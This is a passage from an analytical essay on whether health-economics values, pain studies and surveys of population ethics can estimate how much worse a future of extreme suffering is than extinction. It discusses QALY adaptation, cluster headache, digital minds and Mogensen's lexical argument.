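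**Changed use of the scale.** Someone who rates their life at 7 out of 10 after an injury may mean 7 for a person in their situation. Researchers call this a response shift, and it would raise ratings even if the person felt no better. To reduce this problem, Bruno and colleagues used a scale whose ends were memories from the person's own life, and most people still gave high ratings. Paraplegics also tend to remember their past as happier than other people remember theirs, which would lower their ratings on such a scale.

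The bottom of that scale is less reliable than the top. People had to choose their best period from before the syndrome, but their worst could come from any time, including the first weeks after the stroke. If those weeks were worse than anything before them, they lowered the bottom of the scale, so the same present feeling would get a higher number. In the Swedish time trade-off, people chose between lengths of life instead of using number labels. They still had to imagine full health, which someone disabled for decades may do badly.

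A person may report a good life only because they have lowered their expectations. Schneider notes that critics of using patients' own values raise this worry, along with denial, because such patients might underestimate how much a treatment would help them. The worry is reasonable when the choice is about a cure, but it is a much weaker reason to think that someone who enjoys their life would be better off dead.

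The evidence can't cleanly separate lower expectations from real adaptation. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy group had reordered their needs and values, while the unhappy group could not let go of their old ones. A former runner who now cares more about her grandchildren has changed what she wants, and it would be odd to call her happiness with them an error. Someone who has learned to expect neglect from a bad nursing home might give the same rating, but she has lowered her expectations rather than adapted in this sense.

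Surveys leave out people who died or could not answer. In the locked-in survey, 103 of the 168 people invited are missing from the analysis. If all of them were unhappy, the happy share would be 28% instead of 72%, and if all were happy, it would be 89%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who skipped the wellbeing questions had more pain and less education than the others, and Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases made the results look too good.

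If unhappy patients died sooner, that could also explain why people who had spent longer in the syndrome were happier, but deaths among stable patients alone could hardly have turned a miserable majority into a happy one. More than 80% of patients survive for ten years once their condition is stable. If 20 out of 100 stable patients died, all of them unhappy, and 72% of the 80 survivors were happy, that would still be about 58 of the original 100. This calculation leaves out people who died before they were stable, some of them after doctors or families decided to stop treatment.

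Evidence that unhappiness itself shortens life is suggestive at best. In the cohort study *Temporal change in the association between life satisfaction and functional decline*, people in the second-lowest quarter for life satisfaction died at about half the rate of those in the lowest quarter over eight years. But only 19 people died in the two groups combined, and the margin of error includes the possibility of no difference.

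The other surveys have similar gaps. In the Swedish study of older people, women and the oldest people were less likely to reply, and both groups were more likely to be in states below zero. A postal form also misses anyone too ill to fill it in. Following people over time helps only partly, because some drop out. The British data contain 3,442 yearly observations of severely disabled people, but only 1,723 come from people who answered every year.

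The remaining explanation concerns outsiders. Schneider argues that when healthy people imagine ten years of limited mobility, they think of what they would lose and overlook everything that would stay the same. A paralysed person spends much of the day thinking about work, friends or the news. Oswald and Powdthavee describe a theory that fits this pattern, by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, in which people attend to an event, react to it, explain it to themselves and then adapt, which means they think about it less.

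### Mental illness

If adaptation depends on attention, people should adapt badly to conditions that keep drawing their attention. Depression is a likely example, since it affects whatever a person thinks about. In the Swedish values, severe anxiety or depression lowers the value of a person's health more than any other problem. Someone with only that problem gets a value of 0.72, compared with 0.84 for severe pain alone. Burström and colleagues report that other studies also find mood problems weighing more heavily when people value their own state than when they value an imagined one.

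So the usual pattern partly reverses, and outsiders tend to underrate mental illness compared with physical illness, though not necessarily in absolute terms. Anxiety and depression have a smaller effect in the Swedish set than in the older UK set, as does every other kind of problem except difficulty with usual activities.

The public probably overestimates how bad life with paralysis or dependence is for most of the people who live it, so basing the badness ratio k on the public's values would make it too high. Lowering k for this reason would be a mistake for states that people do not get used to. Whether anybody would adapt to torture, or whether artificial minds would adapt to anything, is a separate question.

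### Should public values count against a longer life?

Health services apply the public's values to patients who may rate their own lives differently. Schneider accepts that the public should have a say in how to spend money on health, but argues that a longer life should never be counted as a loss because of the public's negative values. Healthy people overestimate how bad illness is, and the surveys ask them only about their own lives. Even if some of them did want other people in bad states to die sooner, Schneider thinks a liberal society should disregard that wish, as it disregards racist preferences about who gets treatment.

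Schneider estimates that about 1.5% of adults in England live in states that have values below zero in the older UK value set. These negative values occasionally have a visible effect on decisions. When NICE appraised nusinersen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, in 2019, four of the seven living states in the model had negative values for one group of patients, so longer survival in those states lowered the estimated QALYs. More often, the negative values are hidden within a positive average.

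In Schneider's example, Alice's value of −0.1 makes a health service refuse a treatment that would give her, Bob and Claire ten more years each. The original paper gave the extra cost as £19,000, which Schneider's *Correction to: The QALY is ableist* (2024) changed to £38,000. The example needs the higher figure, charged for each patient. At £19,000 each, treating all three would cost £57,000 for 5 QALYs, or £11,400 per QALY, well under the assumed limit of £20,000. With £38,000 each, the totals are:

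| Patients treated | Alice's value | Total cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and Claire | not included | £76,000 | 6 | £12,667 |
| All three | −0.1 | £114,000 | 5 | £22,800 |
| All three | 0 | £114,000 | 6 | £19,000 |
| All three | 0.34 | £114,000 | 9.4 | £12,128 |

The last row gives Alice the lowest value in the Swedish set and leaves the other two patients as they were.

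Raising Alice's value to zero gets her the treatment only because Bob and Claire gain enough to justify the cost of treating her too. If the health service assessed her alone, it would refuse to pay £38,000 for no QALYs. If her value were 0.34, it would pay about £11,200 per QALY and accept. A minimum of zero is therefore weak protection, and Schneider calls it a minimal constraint. One stronger proposal, by Erik Nord and others, counts every added year of life as a full QALY, whatever the person's health.

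Treatments that improve health pose a harder problem for Schneider. Negative values help these patients, because lifting someone out of a very bad state counts for more QALYs. Schneider concedes this and says the argument may not apply to treatments that mainly affect quality of life. But using negative values for some treatments and not others gives inconsistent totals. Suppose one drug keeps a dying patient alive for ten years in a state valued at −0.5, and a second drug raises that value to 0.5. Under Schneider's rule, the first counts as 0 QALYs and the second as 10, for a total of 10. A single drug that did both would give ten years at 0.5, or 5 QALYs.

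Setting all negative values to zero removes the inconsistency. The second drug then earns 5 QALYs, but the improvement from −0.5 to 0 counts for nothing, even though it may matter most to the patient. In *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*, John, Millum and Wasserman discuss a more general difficulty they call the "QALY trap". Avoiding discrimination seems to require valuing all lives equally when saving them, which is hard to combine with giving credit for better health.

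Some critics, including David Whitehurst, would change how the questionnaires describe disability, because they blame those descriptions and not the QALY itself. The reply *Improved health state descriptions will not benefit disabled patients under QALY-based assessment* (2018) argues that better descriptions would not remove the potential for discrimination. *QALYs disability discrimination and the role of adaptation* attributes a different defence to Nielsen, that cost-effectiveness is only one of the considerations officials weigh. Schneider agrees that a health service would probably pay for a severely disabled child's feeding tube whatever the result of the calculation. But officials can't correct for a negative value if they don't know it is there.

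Even a complete ban on negative values would leave disabled people with other disadvantages. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* compares two ways to treat ten people. Those without a disability would gain 20 years each, and those with one would gain 15 years each at a value of 0.8. Treating nine people without a disability and one disabled person yields 192 QALYs, while treating five of each yields 160. If every year counted fully, the totals would be 195 and 175, and the first plan would still rank higher because the disabled people gain fewer years.

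The cost of care can also count against survival. *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* models treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. In the model, a treatment that delayed both decline and death was less valuable than one that delayed only decline, partly because patients who live longer need years of expensive care. Three of the paper's authors work for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells treatments for the disease, so they have an interest in methods that favour longer survival.

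The right to refuse treatment, on which Schneider relies, also does nothing for someone in lasting misery who needs no treatment to stay alive.

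## Whether values for illness can be applied to extreme suffering

Someone who wants to know how bad a future of suffering would be could borrow a number from health economics. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People value some states of health below zero.
2. The numbers measure how bad those states are.
3. The worst futures resemble those states, or lie further along the same scale.
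4. So the numbers tell us how such futures compare with non-existence.

The worst state in the 2026 UK value set, for example, has a value of −0.567. If a year in a future full of suffering were equally bad, and a year in a good future were worth 1, the badness ratio k would be about 0.57. The funder's two projects are worth the same when k is 9, so at 0.57 the funder would choose the extinction project.

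The surveys leave little doubt that many people value some states below zero. It is much less clear what the numbers measure.

### Pain in the DALY and the QALY

*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) estimated the weights used to calculate DALYs in a worldwide comparison of diseases and injuries. It combined surveys of about 61,000 people. Most questions briefly described two imaginary people and asked which was healthier. As in other choice experiments, the researchers inferred how far apart the two states were from the share of people who picked each one. They used other questions, which compared preventing deaths with preventing illness, to place the results on the DALY scale, where 1 is as bad as being dead.

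The last phase of cancer, kidney disease or liver disease got a weight of 0.540 with pain relief and 0.569 without it. The gap of 0.029 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. If the weights measured suffering, a year of pain relief for a dying person would do only as much good as 11 extra days of healthy life.

Two later surveys used the same kind of question but produced weights in the opposite order. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) had 3,994 respondents, and *Disability weight measurement for the severity of different diseases in Wuhan, China* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) had 5,750.

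| Survey | Dying, with pain relief | Dying, without pain relief |
|---|---|---|
| Salomon and colleagues | 0.540 | 0.569 |
| Netherlands | 0.540 | 0.499 |
| Wuhan | 0.568 | 0.344 |

The Wuhan weights imply that a year of pain relief does as much harm as losing 82 days of healthy life. Probably no one in Wuhan believes this. But respondents were asked who is healthier, and a man whose pain is relieved by morphine is still dying. His need for strong drugs may even make him sound sicker. Salomon and colleagues wanted to measure lost health, not lost welfare, so these may be sensible answers to the question they asked, but they are useless for measuring suffering.

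The QALY does better on this point because it is based on surveys in which people say which life they would prefer. Derek Foster, who researches measures of wellbeing, discusses QALYs in comments on a mental health report by CEARCH, a group that evaluates charitable causes. He notes that pain gets one of the highest weights in the EQ-5D, but he suspects that QALYs still neglect extreme pain, because analysts limit how negative the values can be and most respondents have never felt such pain.

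The cap could greatly understate extreme suffering. Suppose a person would give up twenty healthy days to avoid one day of the worst pain they can imagine. That day has a value of −20, but a survey with a floor of −1 would record it as −1. Foster tentatively suggests a scale with no fixed ends, on which 1 might stand for a level of wellbeing that only 5% of a population exceeds, and extreme experiences could score well above 1 or well below −1. Researchers would still need a way to determine those scores.

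### What health questionnaires leave out

Imagine a prisoner whose captors torture her every day. The EQ-5D would record only that she can walk and wash herself, can't do any of her usual activities, and is in extreme pain and extremely anxious. The Swedish experience-based value set would give her state a value of about 0.49, roughly halfway between being dead and full health. A value set based on the public's preferences would give a lower value, but the same one it gives a hospital patient with those symptoms.

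The questionnaire doesn't record that somebody is hurting the prisoner on purpose, that she can't leave, or that she has no reason to expect it to stop. Its designers wanted to compare treatments, so they had no need to ask about these things. But such omissions can change a value a great deal. When Salomon and colleagues added trouble communicating and relating to other people to their description of complete hearing loss, its weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296. Each addition raised the weight more than sixfold, so a value that leaves out captivity and cruelty is a poor guide to the prisoner's life.

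Respondents in a time trade-off also have a way out that a captive may not, since they can choose to die, and even the worst life on offer usually ends after ten years. Salomon and colleagues tested whether duration matters by asking some people to imagine states that lasted a week and others to imagine the same states for life. The results were almost identical. That is reassuring about judgements of who is healthier, but a person can be as unhealthy in the first week of torment as in the fortieth year, yet find only the first week bearable.

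A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. If a patient's illness really is worse than being dead, and a prisoner has all the same symptoms and is also being tortured, then the prisoner's state is presumably worse than being dead too. This argument requires only that the sign of the patient's value is correct. It doesn't establish how far below zero the prisoner's value is, so it can't give a value for k.

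### The most painful conditions

Cluster headache is probably the best-studied example of extreme pain. Its attacks cause pain around one eye or temple, last between 15 minutes and three hours, and often come several times a day. *Der Cluster Headache Impact Questionnaire* (Kamm, Straube and Ruscheweyh, 2025) reports that between 41 and 124 people in 100,000 have it at some point in their lives, and that English speakers also call it "suicide headache".

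*Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (2021) describes an online survey of 1,604 people with the condition. They rated an attack from 0 to 10, along with any other painful conditions on a list that they had experienced:

| Condition | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Cluster headache | 9.7 |
| Labour | 7.2 |
| Pancreatitis | 7.0 |
| Kidney stones | 6.9 |

The comparison between cluster headache and labour is fairly strong because the same people had felt both. The ratings mean less on their own, because everyone in the survey had cluster headache, which may have set their idea of a 10. A woman who has never had it might give labour a 9. The survey also relied on memory and on people who chose to take part. Because 72% of respondents gave an attack the maximum rating, the scale could not show how much worse some attacks were than others.

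The Global Burden of Disease study leaves out cluster headache. Husøy, Adarmouch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* that it is too rare to have much effect on population health, and that reliable estimates would probably need surveys of more than 100,000 people. Even if the study included it, it would count for little in DALYs. A patient who has four one-hour attacks a day for eight weeks is in pain for 224 hours, or a little over nine days. At the maximum disability weight of 1, those eight weeks would count as about nine lost days of healthy life.

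Husøy and colleagues add that the study doesn't count any burden between headaches, when people dread the next attack and restrict their lives to avoid it. This omission seems to matter for cluster headache. *Clinical factors influencing the impact of cluster headache* reports that 190 of 224 patients scored in the severe range on a questionnaire about how headaches affect their lives. Anxiety and pain intensity both predicted a severe score.

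None of these studies asked patients to compare their lives with being dead. A rating of 10 describes an attack, and a person who has several attacks a day may still want to live for the hours between them. So the ratings can't be converted into QALY values, even at the top of the scale.

### Whether intensity rises faster than ratings

A patient who rates one pain at 5 and another at 10 may mean that the second is more than twice as bad. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) proposes that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that they happen often enough to matter for policy. Some specialised scales already work in a similar way. On one scale for cluster headache, a 10 is ten times as bad as a 5. On Schmidt's index of insect stings, each point stands for ten times as much pain as the point before.

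The choice of scale can decide which of two conditions is worse. Suppose one condition causes five hours of pain at 8 and another causes one hour at 10. If an 8 always counts as 8 units of pain an hour, the totals are:

| How the scale works | Five hours at 8 | One hour at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every point adds the same amount | 40 | 10 |
| The step from 8 to 10 is as large as the step from 0 to 8 | 40 | 16 |
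| Above 8, every point multiplies the pain by ten | 40 | 800 |

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy tested their idea in a small online survey, with 97 respondents after they removed 13 likely bots. They asked people how many times worse their most painful experience was than their second most painful. Half said it was at least twice as bad. Respondents also scored both experiences from 0 to 10. Among the 65 people with consistent answers, 86% gave a larger ratio than their scores implied. For example, someone who gave scores of 10 and 8 might say the first pain was three times as bad, although 10 divided by 8 is only 1.25.

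Seven doublings would take the mildest pain to one more than a hundred times as intense, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think a person's experiences could easily include that many steps. But their survey asked only about the gap between the worst two experiences. If extreme pains are as unusual as they believe, that gap will tend to be larger than the ones further down, so assuming seven gaps of that size could exaggerate the range. People may also say "five times worse" when they mean "much worse". The survey is decent evidence that scores near 10 understate differences in intensity, but weak evidence for a factor of a hundred.

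The philosopher Michael Plant defends the ordinary reading of such scales, arguing that people treat the points as equally spaced because that is the easiest way to make themselves understood. In a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing, 56% of participants said they used the scale this way. But the survey was about life satisfaction, where few answers concern agony. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy therefore suggest that both sides could be right, with even spacing up to about 8 or 9 and much larger increases in intensity above that. This is plausible, but they arrived at it by reconciling existing results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

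Other objections come from biology. A neuron has to pause after it fires, which limits how much activity a brain can produce. Feelings also use energy, so evolution should favour pains just strong enough to make an animal act. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that the limit set by neurons could be very high, and that a system built to add up many separate causes of pain needs a wide range in case they all occur together. Neither the objections nor the replies indicate whether the range is ten, a hundred or a thousand.

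A critic could also say that "a hundred times as intense" is a choice of units, since marking a ruler in millimetres doesn't make anything longer. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer with a thought experiment in which a person whose pain rises from nothing in tiny amounts reports each increase they notice. A mind with a wider range would report more steps. This shows that the range isn't purely a matter of units, but not that each step is equally bad. The steps might not be equally bad, because pain may work like hearing, where people notice a change in loudness only when the sound grows by a certain percentage. If pain had to grow by 10% to be noticeable, about 48 steps would cover a hundredfold increase.

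Even a very wide range of pain wouldn't necessarily make k large. The survey also asked about pleasure, and half of the respondents again said their best experience was at least twice as intense as their second best. If the best experiences exceed ordinary pleasures by as much as the worst exceed ordinary pains, a good future with such experiences would also be worth far more.

### Whether people could get used to it

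Many people with serious disabilities rate their lives as good, so outsiders who imagine a terrible future may underestimate how good people would find their lives in it, as they do with paralysis. This is a reasonable worry for some futures. People under a permanent dictatorship could still have friends, children and jokes, and might find their lives worth living, although some might think so because they had learned to expect very little.

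It is much less reasonable for suffering that never lets up, because severe pain, like depression, keeps drawing a person's attention back to it. Using a study by Pyne and others, CEARCH calculates that depressed patients rate depression about 20% worse than the general public does. Part of that gap may be a symptom of depression, which makes people judge most things more harshly.

Cluster headache doesn't show whether people would adapt to continuous agony, because its attacks end. Nobody has surveyed people who have spent years in such agony, and they might be unable to answer. Even if people adapted over months, that wouldn't reduce their suffering on the first day. A torturer could also hinder adaptation by changing methods whenever the victim began to get used to one.

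### Minds that nobody can survey

Every value so far comes from a person who could understand a question about their own life and death. Researchers can't ask a pig to choose between ten years in a cage and dying now, but they can observe how much food an animal will give up to avoid something painful, and use this to rank the things it dislikes. The animal is choosing between two ways of living, though, so its choices don't show where non-existence belongs in the ranking. Its efforts to stay alive don't show this either, since evolution favours animals that avoid death whether or not they enjoy their lives.

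These values also lack a common unit. Assigning 1 to every person's year in full health is already questionable, and assigning 1 to a hen's best year as well would be arbitrary. Suppose all of a hen's feelings, good and bad, are a tenth as strong as a human's. Its worst year could still be as bad relative to its best year as a human's is, so k would be the same, but it would take ten such hens to match one human's suffering.

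Even if a digital mind can answer a time trade-off question, its answer could be worthless as evidence of what it feels. A language model trained on human writing can answer fluently whether or not it feels anything, and its developers can train it to answer differently. A company that profits from digital minds would have a reason to prefer that they say they are happy.

The total also depends on whether time is measured by experience or by the calendar. If a digital mind has a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, and each year of experience has a value of −0.5, the total for that calendar year is −500. An analyst who used calendar time would wrongly get −0.5.

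Some reasons for expecting human pain to have a limit would not apply to software. It has no neurons that must pause after firing, and it didn't evolve to save energy. Its owner could also return it to an earlier state each time it began to adapt to pain. Digital minds might still suffer no more than people do, because their designers might give them, deliberately or by accident, a narrow range of feeling or none. Without trustworthy reports from these minds, an estimate of k for them would have to start from a theory of which systems can suffer and how much. Researchers haven't agreed on such a theory even for animals.

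## How much happiness people and philosophers think can outweigh suffering

Researchers can ask people directly how much happiness makes up for suffering, instead of using values for illness. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine online experiments with 5,776 people in total for *Population ethical intuitions*. In three of them, they asked what share of a population must be happy for the population to be worth having.

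In one of these, 356 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some happy and the rest unhappy. The researchers described a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. Someone at −1 feels only slightly worse than neutral, and someone at +1 only slightly better. Participants then gave the percentage of happy people at which the world would be "overall positive", meaning that it would be better for it to exist than not. Each person answered for one of four combinations:

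| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy (mean answer) | Happy people per unhappy person | Share needed on a literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild | 64.6% | 1.8 | just over 50% |
| Extreme | Extreme | 72.0% | 2.6 | just over 50% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82.0% | 4.5 | just over 99% |
| Extreme | Mild | 61.9% | 1.6 | about 1% |

The last column is for someone who takes "mild" to mean 1 and "extreme" to mean 100, and who counts a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness equally.

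If a share p of the people must be happy for happiness to outweigh suffering, each unhappy life counts p / (1 − p) times as much as each happy one. This is the formula from the standard gamble, with a share of people in place of a probability. For two futures of the same size, the formula gives the badness ratio k. The split of 72% to 28% for extreme happiness and extreme suffering gives a k of about 2.6.

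But the four answers are hard to reconcile. Those about mild happiness imply that the worst suffering imaginable is only 2.5 times as bad as feeling slightly worse than neutral (4.5 divided by 1.8), and those about extreme happiness imply that it is only 1.6 times as bad. On the scale that participants had just read, it is 100 times as bad. David Althaus, who co-wrote the study, makes a similar complaint in a comment on Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* (2022). On these answers, 62% of people must be in perfect bliss to make up for a minority who stub their toes a bit too often. Participants seem to have chosen a comfortable majority of happy people and then adjusted it a little for intensity, so the 2.6 is weak evidence of how bad extreme suffering is.

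In another experiment, the happy people constantly felt as if they were falling in love, and the unhappy ones as if someone were torturing them. The mean answer was 75.6% happy people. This needn't mean that people give suffering extra moral weight, because torture may contain more suffering than love contains happiness. To test this, the researchers told 278 other participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that the people in the imagined world would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The mean was then 61.8%, or 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. Many people therefore weigh happiness and suffering equally, while others weigh suffering more.

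A mean can also hide people who think that no amount of happiness is enough. They could not decline the question, so the closest answer they could give was 100%. If one person in ten did that and the rest answered 69%, the mean would be 72%, as in the table.

The researchers also asked about a world in which everybody spends part of their time happy and part of it unhappy. People wanted 75.0% of the time to be happy, almost exactly the share of people they had wanted to be happy when some people were happy and others were tortured. The participants apparently did not share many philosophers' view that one person's suffering is much harder to justify by someone else's happiness than by that person's own.

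### How the question changes the answer

The same researchers got a very different result in a pilot study with 172 people, which Vinding describes. Participants imagined a button that would create a world with ten people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant would press it only if there were at least 1,000 happy people, a ratio of 100 to 1. In the earlier example, the funder's two projects are worth the same when k is 9. The funder would choose the extinction project based on the percentage answers, but the other project based on the pilot result.

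The two questions differed in several ways. Participants in the pilot had to act, and Caviola and colleagues suggest that many people would refuse to cause suffering even for the sake of a world they consider good on balance, though other effects of the wording may contribute. The pilot's world also didn't exist yet, and Vinding suggests that people find it easier to judge lives on their own when those lives are in a separate world and can't affect anyone in ours. The answer format probably mattered too. A mean of 99%, which is a ratio of about 100 to 1, would require almost everyone to answer close to 100%, whereas a person can type 1,000 into an empty box.

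An older pilot by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, with only 14 people, also used a button, which would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it. The lowest number of minutes of pleasure anyone would accept was 800. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough.

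The format in which people answer can have a large effect, even though it shouldn't matter. Althaus reports that the median ratio was 8.5 when participants gave their answer as a multiplier, compared with 3 to 4 in the usual format. That difference is larger than the one between mild and extreme feelings in the table.

Population size also affects people's preferences. In another of the nine experiments, participants preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 to one of 1,000, but on average they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. When the civilisations were unhappy, the preference for the smaller population grew stronger as the numbers rose. Some participants may have worried about crowding, although the researchers had given each civilisation several Earth-like planets. A ratio from a question about 1,000 people may not hold for a future with trillions.

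The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the paper in 2025. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, rates the work highly but thinks the wording of the question may create the asymmetry. Participants said what share of people would have to be happy for a world to be clearly good, but were not asked what share would have to be unhappy for it to be clearly bad. Someone who thinks that any world with between 38% and 62% happy people is too close to call would answer 62% to both questions, which means they treat happiness and suffering alike. This is a serious objection to the 61.8% figure, and researchers could easily test it by asking both questions.

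The other reviewer, an anonymous economist, is more sceptical. *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) praises the design of the experiments but objects to their utilitarian framework, which participants had to accept to answer. According to David Reinstein's summary of both evaluations, the reviewer also points out that fewer than half of the participants in one experiment noticed that two populations contained the same total happiness, and that the average of several moral positions may be a position nobody holds. The reviewer accepts that comparisons between versions of a question remain valid despite some of these problems, because the problems affect every version alike. However, estimating k requires the level of the answers, not just the differences between them.

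In 2015, Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering, asked 99 online workers to imagine a genie who offers extra years of happy, youthful life to anyone who first burns in petrol for one minute (Reducing Suffering, *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare*). According to Vinding, around 45% said they would refuse no matter how many years they got.

With 99 people, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points in either direction, and paid online workers aren't a random sample of the public. Tomasik lists other problems. Some people may not have trusted the genie, or may have expected to live with the burns, since the question didn't say they would heal. Others may not want a very long life. One answer option ranged from 15 years to a trillion trillion trillion years, which may have influenced people and makes it impossible to calculate an average. The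 survey shows that a few philosophers aren't the only people who would refuse the suffering no matter how much happy life they got in return, but it doesn't show how common that view is.

Survey respondents also face no consequences for refusing such trades. One commenter on Vinding's post argues that people reject them mainly where they have no experience, and points out that people accept labour pains, war and dangerous jobs in real life. Another replies that there is an empathy gap, in which people who feel well can't grasp how bad extreme suffering is and people in agony can't care about future pleasure. If so, neither group is an ideal judge of these trades.

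### Symmetric, weighted and lexical views

Philosophers disagree about how much happiness can outweigh suffering, and an example helps to compare their main answers. In a world where 900 people have lives at +50 and 100 people have lives at −100, total happiness is 45,000 and total suffering is 10,000.

| View | Value of a world | Compared with an empty world |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | happiness − suffering | better, at +35,000 |
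| Weighted, with a weight of 3 | happiness − 3 × suffering | better, at +15,000 |
| Weighted, with a weight of 5 | happiness − 5 × suffering | worse, at −5,000 |
| Lexical, with a threshold at −100 | no happiness can offset a life at or below the threshold | worse, however many happy people there are |

The word "lexical" comes from the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. On a lexical view, people compare two worlds by their extreme suffering first, and happiness only breaks ties. Strict negative utilitarianism, by contrast, gives happiness no weight even against a headache. The forum post *Against Negative Utilitarianism* dismisses the strict view as trivially false, because it makes preventing a pinprick more important than any amount of happiness, and treats the version with a threshold as the serious one. *Against Lexical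 Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* criticises that version but first describes its appeal. No amount of money would persuade most people to give up someone they love, and many feel the same about accepting extreme suffering.

According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, the philosopher Clark Wolf thinks that pleasure has positive value but is not the opposite of pain and cannot cancel it as a credit cancels a debt.

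The badness ratio k combines a moral weight with a claim about intensity. Suppose the worst lives are 20 times as far below neutral as the best lives are above it. On a symmetric view k is then 20, so a person can weigh happiness and suffering equally and still think a future of suffering would be far worse than extinction. If suffering gets a weight of 3, k is 60, and on a lexical view k has no finite value.

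Symmetric and weighted views both imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a world with any number of lives in hell could still be good if it also had enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Vinding says that MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his own view. Giving suffering more weight only raises the number of barely good lives needed to outweigh the lives in hell.

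### Mogensen's argument for a lexical view

In *The weight of suffering* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who also co-wrote the survey paper, shows that a few ordinary-looking assumptions lead to a lexical view. He does not endorse this conclusion, but wants to find out what people must give up to avoid it.

The argument has five premises:

1. **Completeness.** Of any two populations, at least one is as good as the other.
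2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Separability.** Adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better.
4. **Torture beats numbers.** Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
5. **Good lives can always be outweighed.** However many wonderful lives a change adds, it makes things worse if it also adds enough lives that are not worth living, even if those are only slightly bad.

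The first four premises imply that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose it were no worse than, say, a million of them. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and repeating this step shows that ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones, which contradicts premise 4.

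Now take any population X and add a trillion blissful lives, Y. By premise 5 there is some number n such that adding Y along with n slightly bad lives makes X worse. But one tortured life is worse than those n lives, so exchanging them for it makes things worse still. In order from best to worst:

X, then X + Y + n slightly bad lives, then X + Y + one tortured life

The trillion blissful lives therefore can't make up for one tortured life. The same proof works for any larger number of blissful lives.

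Each premise has its opponents:

| Premise | Who rejects it | What the rejection costs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ruth Chang, Derek Parfit | Some populations become impossible to rank, and a weaker form of the conclusion remains |
| Transitivity | Stuart Rachels, Larry Temkin | "Better than" can go round in a circle |
| Separability | Average utilitarians, and those who think extra lives matter less in a large population | Whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were |
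| Torture beats numbers | Total utilitarians | Enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony |
| Good lives can always be outweighed | Lexical total utilitarians, such as Jacob Nebel | Some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones |

Without completeness, the proof still shows that some number of tortured lives can't be offset, even if one of them can. Mogensen cites 10²⁸ future people as a conservative expectation. If the number that can't be offset is ten billion, a future of that size would exceed it if more than one life in every billion billion were tortured.

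A symmetric view rejects premise 4, and so does a weighted view with any finite weight. If a tortured life is a million times as bad as a slightly bad one, then more than a million slightly bad lives are worse than one tortured life. Many people find it hard to accept that enough slightly bad lives could be worse than ten billion tortured ones, but some philosophers see nothing repugnant in this.

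Nebel and others avoid the conclusion by giving each life two numbers. The first measures what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second measures more trivial goods and bads. In the simplest version, the ranking is lexical, meaning the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. An excellent life might be (1, 0), a slightly bad one (0, −1) and a tortured one (−1, 0). One excellent life and a billion slightly bad ones add up to (1, −1,000,000,000), which is still better than nothing, so premise 5 is false. Two excellent lives and a tortured one add up to (1, 0), so happiness can offset torture.

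Premise 5 also affects how good we should judge the world to be now. Mogensen notes that most animals die young, often painfully, and that their lives may be slightly worse than not existing. Ants alone number perhaps 10,000 trillion. If enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones, those animals could easily make the present world bad on balance. If premise 5 is false, an optimist can say that the best human lives outweigh all these animal lives.

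Some people reach a lexical view through Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, rather than through an argument like this. The citizens' perfect happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a locked room, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because it is wrong to use a child in this way, not because the city is worse than nothing. Leaving doesn't help the child, after all. When he imagines that the child suffers in a distant country, and that helping would destroy the city's happiness, his own reaction disappears. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says that he keeps his intuition about a similar case after the same change. The story is therefore weak evidence for a lexical view, since the people who are moved by it disagree about why.

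### The objection from small steps

If agony can't be offset but milder suffering can, there must be a point between them where this changes. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* that no such point exists. The title refers to a well-known puzzle about whether specks of dust in enough people's eyes could together be worse than one person being tortured.

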